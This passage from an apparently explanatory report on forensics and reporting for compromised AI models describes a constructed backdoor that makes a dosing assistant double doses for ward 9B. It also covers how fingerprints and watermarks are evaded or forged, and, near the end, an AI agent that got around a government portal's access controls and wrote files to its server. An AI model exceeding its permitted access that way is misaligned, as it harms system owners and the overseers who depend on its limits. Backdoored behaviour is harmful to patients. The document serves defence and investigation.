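The operator should withdraw B, C and D immediately. It should also stop using E, F and H for dosing until someone has rebuilt them from clean files or established that they are safe. Rebuilding a fine-tuned model will often take less work than searching for every trigger it might contain.

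### Testing descent from the weights

If H's owner has lost the records or won't share them, investigators can test whether H is related to one of the operator's models. If they have the weights of both models, they can use a test from *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025). The test can reject the null hypothesis that the two models started training from independent random weights.

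The test relies on the hidden units in each layer, small calculations whose order doesn't affect the model's answers. Random starting weights make each unit different. Fine-tuning normally leaves each unit in its position, so unit 512 in a fine-tuned model still resembles unit 512 in its parent. In an unrelated model, the closest match could be at any position.

The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other, then measures how well their positions agree. With four units, all four positions would agree by chance once in 24 tries (4 × 3 × 2 × 1). Real layers have thousands of units, so close agreement by chance is practically impossible.

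Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 models with the same architecture. The test identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent. One of the related models had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens. A simpler comparison of the models' outputs was unreliable. By that measure, CodeLlama, which derives from Llama 2, was further from Llama 2 than some independently trained models were.

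Someone hiding a model's origin can defeat this version by shuffling the hidden units, which leaves the model's answers unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore propose another version. It matches the units twice, once with each of two sets of weights that have to be shuffled together, and checks whether the matchings agree. It doesn't give exact p-values, but in their tests it separated related from unrelated pairs of models, and it still worked after they retrained single layers from scratch. It also showed which layers of Llama 3.1-8B the developers had probably reused in a smaller model, which would help in tracing a model assembled from parts.

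Both versions treat a distilled student as independent if it started from its own random weights. They also can't distinguish a parent from a sibling.

### Testing descent from answers

The test from Nikolić and colleagues needs only the models' answers to prompts. Investigators send the same random prompts to the suspect model, the possible parent and a set of unrelated control models, and compare the first token of each answer. The null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more often than with a control model. The test has to reject this hypothesis for every control model.

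In a constructed example with 1,000 prompts, H agrees with the possible parent on 520 and with the closest control model on 430. The standard error of the difference between the two shares is about

√(0.475 × 0.525 × 2/1,000) ≈ 0.022

where 0.475 is the average of the two shares. The observed difference of 0.09 is about four standard errors, and the chance of one that large is about 0.00003.

Such a result establishes unusual similarity, but derivation is only one possible cause. Kuditipudi and colleagues found that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its real derivative. When Nikolić and colleagues used more prompts, their test found more of the true descendants but also wrongly flagged more unrelated models, because it began to detect weaker similarities.

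The test's precision depends heavily on the choice of control models. With four randomly chosen controls, more than nine in ten of its positive findings were wrong in a varied collection that included medical and coding models. For a dosing assistant, the controls should include other medical models. The tests covered models with up to 4 billion parameters, so the error rates may differ for larger ones.

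### Testing descent from the training order

A language model remembers recent training examples slightly better than early ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues use this to test the null hypothesis that a suspect model is independent of a particular training run. The developer must have shuffled the training data and kept a record of the order. Investigators measure the probability the suspect model assigns to each example in a sample of the training data, then calculate the correlation between those probabilities and the examples' positions in the order. In an unrelated model, the correlation should be close to zero.

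The correlation is small even in a related model, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. The correlation's standard error is about 1/√n for n examples, so a correlation of 0.01 would be one standard error from zero with 10,000 examples and ten with a million. Comparison with an independent reference model cut the number of examples needed by about a factor of ten, because it corrects for texts that are easy for any model to predict.

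Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 fine-tuned models. Among the models derived from Pythia, the three weakest results all came from small models whose training had noticeably damaged their general language ability. The test also worked without access to the suspect model's probabilities, which it estimated from the model's answers.

Testing a text is harder when its source model is hidden. One method needed several hundred thousand tokens. Another needed only a few hundred, but investigators would have to retrain part of the original model several times on reshuffled data. In small experiments, the second method stopped working once someone had fine-tuned the suspect model on 1% as many documents as the original training run used.

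| Test | Null hypothesis | Access needed | Errors found | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | The models started from independent random weights | Weights of both models | Missed none of 69 related pairs; users set the false-alarm rate of the exact version | Shuffled hidden units, in the exact version; distillation into a separately trained model |
| Nikolić and colleagues | The suspect is no more like the parent than like a control | Answers from all the models | 5–10% of positive findings wrong; 10–20% of derived models missed | Heavy retraining, poor controls, deliberate changes to answers |
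| Kuditipudi and colleagues | The suspect is independent of the training run | Ordered training data; the suspect's probabilities or answers | p-value of 10⁻⁸ or less for all but six models; users set the false-alarm rate | No record of the order; retraining that badly damages a small model |

Even a perfect result from these tests wouldn't show whether H came from A or from B. B is an altered copy of A, so both have the same random starting weights and early training order, and they give almost the same answers to ordinary prompts. With H's weights, investigators could subtract A and look for the intruder's change in what remains:

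H − A = (B − A) + (H − B)

If H came from B, the difference H − A contains the intruder's whole change (B − A) plus the partner's fine-tuning (H − B). If H came directly from A, the difference should contain little that resembles the intruder's change, unless the partner trained on similar data. This simple check is not an established test with known error rates.

### Deliberate concealment and false claims

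Someone who knows how a test works can try to evade it. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports attacks that completely bypass most existing fingerprinting schemes, for example by recognising the test prompts or suppressing the expected answers. *Stemma* (2026) presents a newer test, based on a model's answers, which assumes nobody has adapted the suspect model to evade it.

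*From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports better results for a fingerprint based on a model's internal calculations. The researchers attacked their own method, using full knowledge of it to train a model to look unrelated to its source. On prompts the owner had kept private, this reduced the model's similarity to the source only to a limited extent. Attacks by outsiders would be more convincing evidence.

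A developer can also falsely claim that someone else's model was built from its own. *SELF* (2025) warns that if a fingerprint depends on chosen inputs, someone can manipulate those inputs to make an unrelated model look like a descendant. In a dispute, an independent examiner should therefore choose the prompts and run the same test on unrelated models.

### Marking each copy of the weights

A forensic watermark could identify a particular copy, which the descent tests can't do. Brown and colleagues hide a 128-bit payload in the weights that records where and when the operator marked the copy, such as the server and the time. If each replica has its own mark, the mark in a stolen copy can identify the replica it came from. The operator then needs a separate approved hash for each replica, because the mark changes the file.

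The software makes tiny changes to R randomly chosen weights. The size of each change is

γ = 6σ/√R

where σ is the standard deviation of the weights in that layer. With 10,000 chosen weights, each change is only 0.06σ. Someone who knows the chosen weights and the direction of each change can add them up. The signal then totals Rγ = 6σ√R, while random variation contributes only about σ√R, so the mark as a whole stands out by a factor of six.

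Fine-tuning can still flip some bits of the payload, so the software adds an error-correcting code called BCH(511,447), whose 64 check bits can correct about seven wrong bits. The payload and check bits total 192 bits, so a 3% error rate means about six wrong bits, just within the code's limit. If the software had to read all 511 bits of a full-length code word, the same error rate would mean about 15 wrong bits, too many to correct.

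In the experiment, fewer than 3% of the bits were wrong after fine-tuning, and the software still recovered the whole payload. To protect the mark, the researchers placed it where a sample of training data had little effect on the weights. Marking took a tenth of a second on one GPU, so the method is fast enough to use on every replica.

The evidence for durability is much weaker. The researchers marked one layer and assumed that others would behave similarly. They fine-tuned the model on only 1.2 million tokens, whereas Zhu and colleagues studied a model that had been further trained on 750 billion. They did not test deliberate removal or the extreme compression that they expect a thief to use.

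*PathMark*, a later paper, reports that continued fine-tuning gradually overwrites marks written directly into weights. It also reports that its own mark, placed in the part of the model that directs work to specialised components, lasted longer. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, but the overwriting is plausible because fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the mark.

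A forged watermark could also mislead an investigation. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025), which predates Brown and colleagues' paper, describes two attacks. In forging, an attacker leaves the weights unchanged and works backwards to a false key that appears to reveal the attacker's mark. In overwriting, the attacker adds a new mark and may destroy the original. The paper proposes a mark based on a cryptographic hash as a defence. An operator can also give an outside timestamping service a hash of each key and payload before releasing the model, to show later that they weren't invented after a theft.

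Investigators need the weights to read Brown and colleagues' mark, so they can't read it if a thief offers the stolen model only through a public interface. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) describes a mark that also uses error correction, but that investigators can recover from answers to ordinary questions. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) puts a mark in the text that a model writes. The detector still recognised 79–81% of marked texts after distillation into another model, and 60–66% after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. However, that mark affects many ordinary answers, so its survival is weak evidence that a rare backdoor would survive too.

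### Showing that a descendant inherited the fault

Proving that a model descends from a compromised one doesn't prove that it inherited the fault. A test could show with near certainty that H is related to the operator's models even if H has never doubled a dose. An unrelated model could also double doses for ward 9B because its developer used the same bad training data.

To find out whether C inherited its fault, investigators can repeat its fine-tuning on the same data, starting from A instead of B. In the constructed case, C doubles 46 of 50 doses and the rebuilt model doubles none, so B's altered weights are the likely cause. The equivalent test for F is to retrain it with A's answers to the same questions in place of B's.

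The tests should cover more than the original symptom. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student often becomes more likely to show traits related to the teacher's, and that a test for the teacher's exact trait can miss this. For the dosing assistant, investigators should also test cases from other wards and with other drugs, and check for errors smaller than a doubled dose.

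If H's owner only lets investigators query the model, they may be able to show that H doubles doses but not where it learned to do so. That evidence is enough for the hospital to stop using H, but investigators would need H's weights or the partner's download record to claim that the intruder caused the fault.

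## Reporting a breach and stating how strong the evidence is

Investigators rarely prove everything people want to know about a breach. They may have firm evidence that someone entered a server, weak evidence that the intruder copied the weights, and no idea who it was. A useful report states each claim separately, with the evidence for it.

| Claim | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that falls short |
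|---|---|---|
| Someone entered the server | Logins or processes that match no approved work, confirmed by another machine's records | One odd alert |
| The intruder read the weights | A storage log that links the read to the intruder's credential or process | Proof that the credential allowed it |
| The weights left the network | Network records that show the transfer, or a recovered copy | A large read inside the network |
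| The intruder changed the model or its configuration | A hash that doesn't match, plus a record of the intruder's write | Strange answers |
| The change caused this harm | A request record that leads to the changed part, and replays that fail only with the change | Harm during the intrusion |
| A named party did it | Details that only that party could have left, or its own records | Tools or credentials that others also had |

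The claims run roughly from easiest to hardest to prove, but an intruder can change a model without copying it, so a report can establish that the model was changed while leaving open whether it was stolen.

### How a claim grows

In this constructed example, the claim gets stronger each time someone repeats it, even though nobody lies. The original claim is that the container on machine B read 40 GB from the weight store.

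1. An analyst writes that a container read 40 GB of weights on 9 May and that she can't match it to an approved job.
2. Her manager tells the board that an intruder accessed the weights.
3. The company tells customers that an intruder may have taken the weights.
4. A journalist writes that hackers stole the model behind a hospital's dosing assistant.
5. The parents of a child who received an overdose that week blame the hackers.

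The analyst's sentence would also be true if an engineer had run an experiment without recording it. The analyst's manager assumed there was an intruder, the company suggested a theft before anyone had checked outgoing traffic, and the parents assumed the model had been changed although nobody had compared its hash.

Investigators can keep a list of claims and mark each one as established, likely, possible or not examined. The "not examined" label keeps readers from assuming that a check was done and found nothing.

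Investigators should also approve the wording of public statements. In the Coalition for Secure AI's sample table of roles, the legal team is accountable for external communications and the AI engineers are only informed. The people who know how strong the evidence is would then see the statement without being consulted on its wording.

### Evidence that others can check

A chain of custody is a record of who held each piece of evidence, when, and what they did with it. For a suspect model, two people could copy the files from replica 4 to two encrypted disks, record a hash of every file, seal one disk and use the other for tests. Each time a disk changes hands, they record the time and names and check the hashes again. Matching hashes show only that the files haven't changed since they were copied, so the second person's signature and the storage log are needed to help establish that the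 files came from that replica.

The stored copy should include everything needed for an exact replay, such as the adapters, system prompt, software version and GPU type. The disks should be clearly labeled and kept offline so that no one puts the faulty model back into service.

Other people must be able to repeat the tests. Investigators should write down the prompts, settings, number of runs and definition of a failure before they see any results. A second examiner can then test the suspect and approved models without knowing which is which.

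A report should also give each test's error rates and the number of tests investigators ran. In a hypothetical example, investigators compare 20 replicas with the approved model and get a p-value of 0.004 for replica 4. If all 20 were sound, the chance of at least one result that extreme would be about 8% (1 − 0.996²⁰). A report that mentions only replica 4 would make the evidence look much stronger than it is. A common mistake is to read this p-value as a 0.4% chance that replica 4 is sound.

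Error rates may also affect whether a court admits the evidence. Under the Daubert standard, US federal judges assess whether an expert's method is reliable, and one factor is its known error rate. In *A new day has dawned*, the lawyer Gold (2026) expects AI cases to test this standard because courts have little experience with claims that someone poisoned a model. If investigators have a mismatched hash and a record of the write, they should present these before any statistical test, because judges and juries are more used to such evidence.

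### Who must be told, and when

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". They report to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, and, where appropriate, to national authorities. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing.

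The Act's wording leaves some doubt about whether the theft of weights counts as a serious incident. *Recital 115* (Mishcon de Reya), part of the Act's explanatory text, refers to serious incidents caused by the development or use of a model and deals with cybersecurity in a separate sentence. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a voluntary code that providers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, is clearer. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches and explicitly includes exfiltration of weights, which it defines to cover unauthorised access as well as transfer. It doesn't mention alteration, but the same deadline probably applies because an intruder who alters stored weights has also accessed them.

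In the US, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The texts in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and New York State Senate's *S. 8828* both require developers to report unauthorised access to model weights, or their modification or theft, only if it "results in death or bodily injury". New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

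| | EU Code of Practice | California | New York, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report goes to | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Stolen weights, nobody hurt | 5 days | No duty under this heading | No duty under this heading |
| Altered weights, nobody hurt | Probably 5 days | No duty under this heading | No duty under this heading |
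| Altered weights, someone hurt | 10 days for a death, 15 for serious harm to health, or 5 if the breach deadline applies | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Deadline runs from | Awareness of the model's involvement | Discovery of the incident | A finding, or facts that support a reasonable belief |

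The Code also gives providers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Its deadlines apply when a provider reasonably suspects that its model was involved, and the first report doesn't need a root-cause analysis. The provider notes what it doesn't know yet, sends updates at least every four weeks, and sends a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must keep its documentation for at least five years, while the minimum under EU law for many logs is six months. It would be sensible to keep the suspect model for at least five years too.

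Under the state laws, by contrast, a developer must connect the breach to an injury before it has to report altered weights, and that connection is among the hardest claims to prove. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that reports are supposed to produce information about such connections. They want developers to report model theft even if nobody is hurt. They add that Illinois uses the same definition of a reportable incident as California and New York, and that even the Hugging Face breach arguably fell outside it.

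The definition also covers only weights. If an intruder edited a dosing assistant's system prompt to make it round doses up, and one patient died, the developer might have no duty to report it in either state. The other kinds of reportable incident involve catastrophic risk, loss of control or a model that deceives its developer.

Ordinary breach-notification laws don't fill this gap. They usually apply when someone obtains personal information, such as medical records or bank details. They may not cover an intruder who steals the dosing assistant's weights or doubles the doses, though they may cover one who reads nurses' conversations with it. Gold gives the example of a poisoned credit-scoring model that harms a group of people without anyone acquiring a record. He thinks the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, has the same gap, but it may be narrower because the GDPR also covers unlawful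 alteration of personal data.

Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for products classed as high-risk, as draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) explains. That duty could eventually cover the dosing assistant, but the EU has postponed most of its rules for high-risk products.

None of the reporting rules in the table requires a developer to tell its customers. California and New York also exempt the reports from public-records requests, so a hospital couldn't obtain one that way.

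### What a late report cost in Australia

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent got around the access controls on an Australian government website that publishes Medicare statistics. The incident shows what happens when a company knows about a breach and the people affected don't, although it involved a website rather than a model server.

According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal*, an AI agent accessed non-public files and wrote files to an internal server during an internal OpenAI evaluation. OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing its agents' activity after the Hugging Face breach. It notified Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 84 days after the access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report* adds that the notice was an email to a public mailbox. Services Australia told the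 national cybersecurity centre on 15 September.

Investigators may have lost evidence because of the delay. If the agency kept its logs for 90 days, the entries for 18 June would have expired on 16 September, six days after OpenAI sent its email. The email took five of those days to reach the cybersecurity centre. If the agency kept its logs for only 30 days, the entries would have expired in July, before OpenAI knew. The published accounts don't give the actual retention period.

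During those 84 days, the agency also had no reason to look for the files the agent had written or to fix a weakness that someone else could have used. Investigators are still examining whether the agent reached three other health and crime-statistics bodies, which faced the same delay.

The government shares some of the blame. *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reports that the prime minister wants to know why the government's own systems missed the breach. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) also reports delays in Canberra.

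The harm seems to have been limited. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. Australia's defence minister gave a better reason for confidence, saying that the portal holds only aggregated statistics and no patient histories. The SBS News headline *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) could still make readers fear for their medical records.

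The laws described above would probably not have helped. Nobody was hurt, so the state laws' rules on physical harm would not have applied. It is unclear whether the EU Code covered an incident in Australia. If it did, and OpenAI learned of the access as late as 31 August, the five-day deadline would have been 5 September. The report would have gone to European authorities, not to Services Australia.

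### Contract terms

Customers therefore need a contract that gives them a right to notice and evidence. Gold advises customers to check that their agreements cover model integrity, compromised suppliers and cooperation after an incident. The table lists terms based on this advice that the seller of a dosing assistant might request, along with the objections a provider would probably raise.

| Term | Likely objection | Possible compromise |
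|---|---|---|
| Notice within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that someone accessed or changed the model | Early findings are often wrong and could cause alarm | A short first notice that marks what is unconfirmed |
| Logs and suspect files kept on request | Storage costs, and other customers' private data | Only records that match the customer's requests, with a time limit |
| Hashes and configuration versions for the customer's requests | They could reveal trade secrets or help an attacker | An independent examiner, or a code that changes with every release |
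| Replays and staff time for an investigation | Cost, and fear that the results will be used in court | A fixed number of hours, and a clause that cooperation is not an admission of fault |
| The same duties for the provider's own suppliers | The cloud company may refuse | Disclosure of which suppliers have not agreed |

The privacy objection is the strongest, because a replica's full log contains other hospitals' conversations, but it doesn't justify withholding a customer's own records. Fear of litigation is also understandable, but a provider that keeps no evidence can't show that it wasn't at fault.

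A small company will often have to accept a large provider's standard terms. It may get better terms by joining a group of buyers or choosing a provider that already offers these rights. It can at least keep its own request records without anyone's permission. Each side should also name a security contact who answers at night, so that an urgent notice doesn't end up in a general mailbox.

### What to put in a notice

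A notice must give customers enough information to work out whether they are affected and what to do. This invented example is about the altered base model with the ward 9B backdoor.

| Part | Constructed entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | Established: someone replaced the weights. Likely: they used a stolen credential. Not examined: whether weights left the network. |
| Affected versions | "Base version 3" as served or downloaded in the period below, and any model built from that copy or trained on its answers |
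| Time window | 3 March, 04:10 UTC, to 12 March, 17:30 UTC |
| Hashes | Altered file: e71b…; approved file: 52ad… (the real notice gives them in full) |
| Known effect | Doubles the dose if the prompt mentions ward 9B |
| Test | 50 prompts with the correct doses; a doubled dose means that the model is affected, but a pass does not clear it |
| Action | Stop using affected copies and replace them with the approved file. Hosted service: restored on 12 March. |
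| Next update | 20 March, with the name and number of a contact |

If investigators are unsure when the change began, they should start the time window at the earliest time it could have begun. Customers can then search their request records for that period. For the hospital, searching is more urgent than testing the model, because a search for "ward 9B" would identify patients who may have received a double dose.

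Hashes help customers who downloaded the file. Those who use the model through the operator's interface can't check them, so the operator should send each of them a list of their requests that the altered model answered.

If the operator publishes the trigger, anyone who reads the notice can use it against copies still in service. But customers need the trigger to test their models and find affected patients. The operator can send it privately to known customers first and publish it once they have had time to act, though this should take hours, not weeks, if the fault endangers patients.

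The notice should also specify which version to return to. The last version from before the breach was discovered may already contain the intruder's change, so the operator should choose one from before the earliest time the intruder could have got in and check its hash. An older version may lack recent safety fixes. If it gives poor dosing advice for reasons unrelated to the breach, the hospital should switch the assistant off and have staff calculate doses by hand until a tested replacement is ready.
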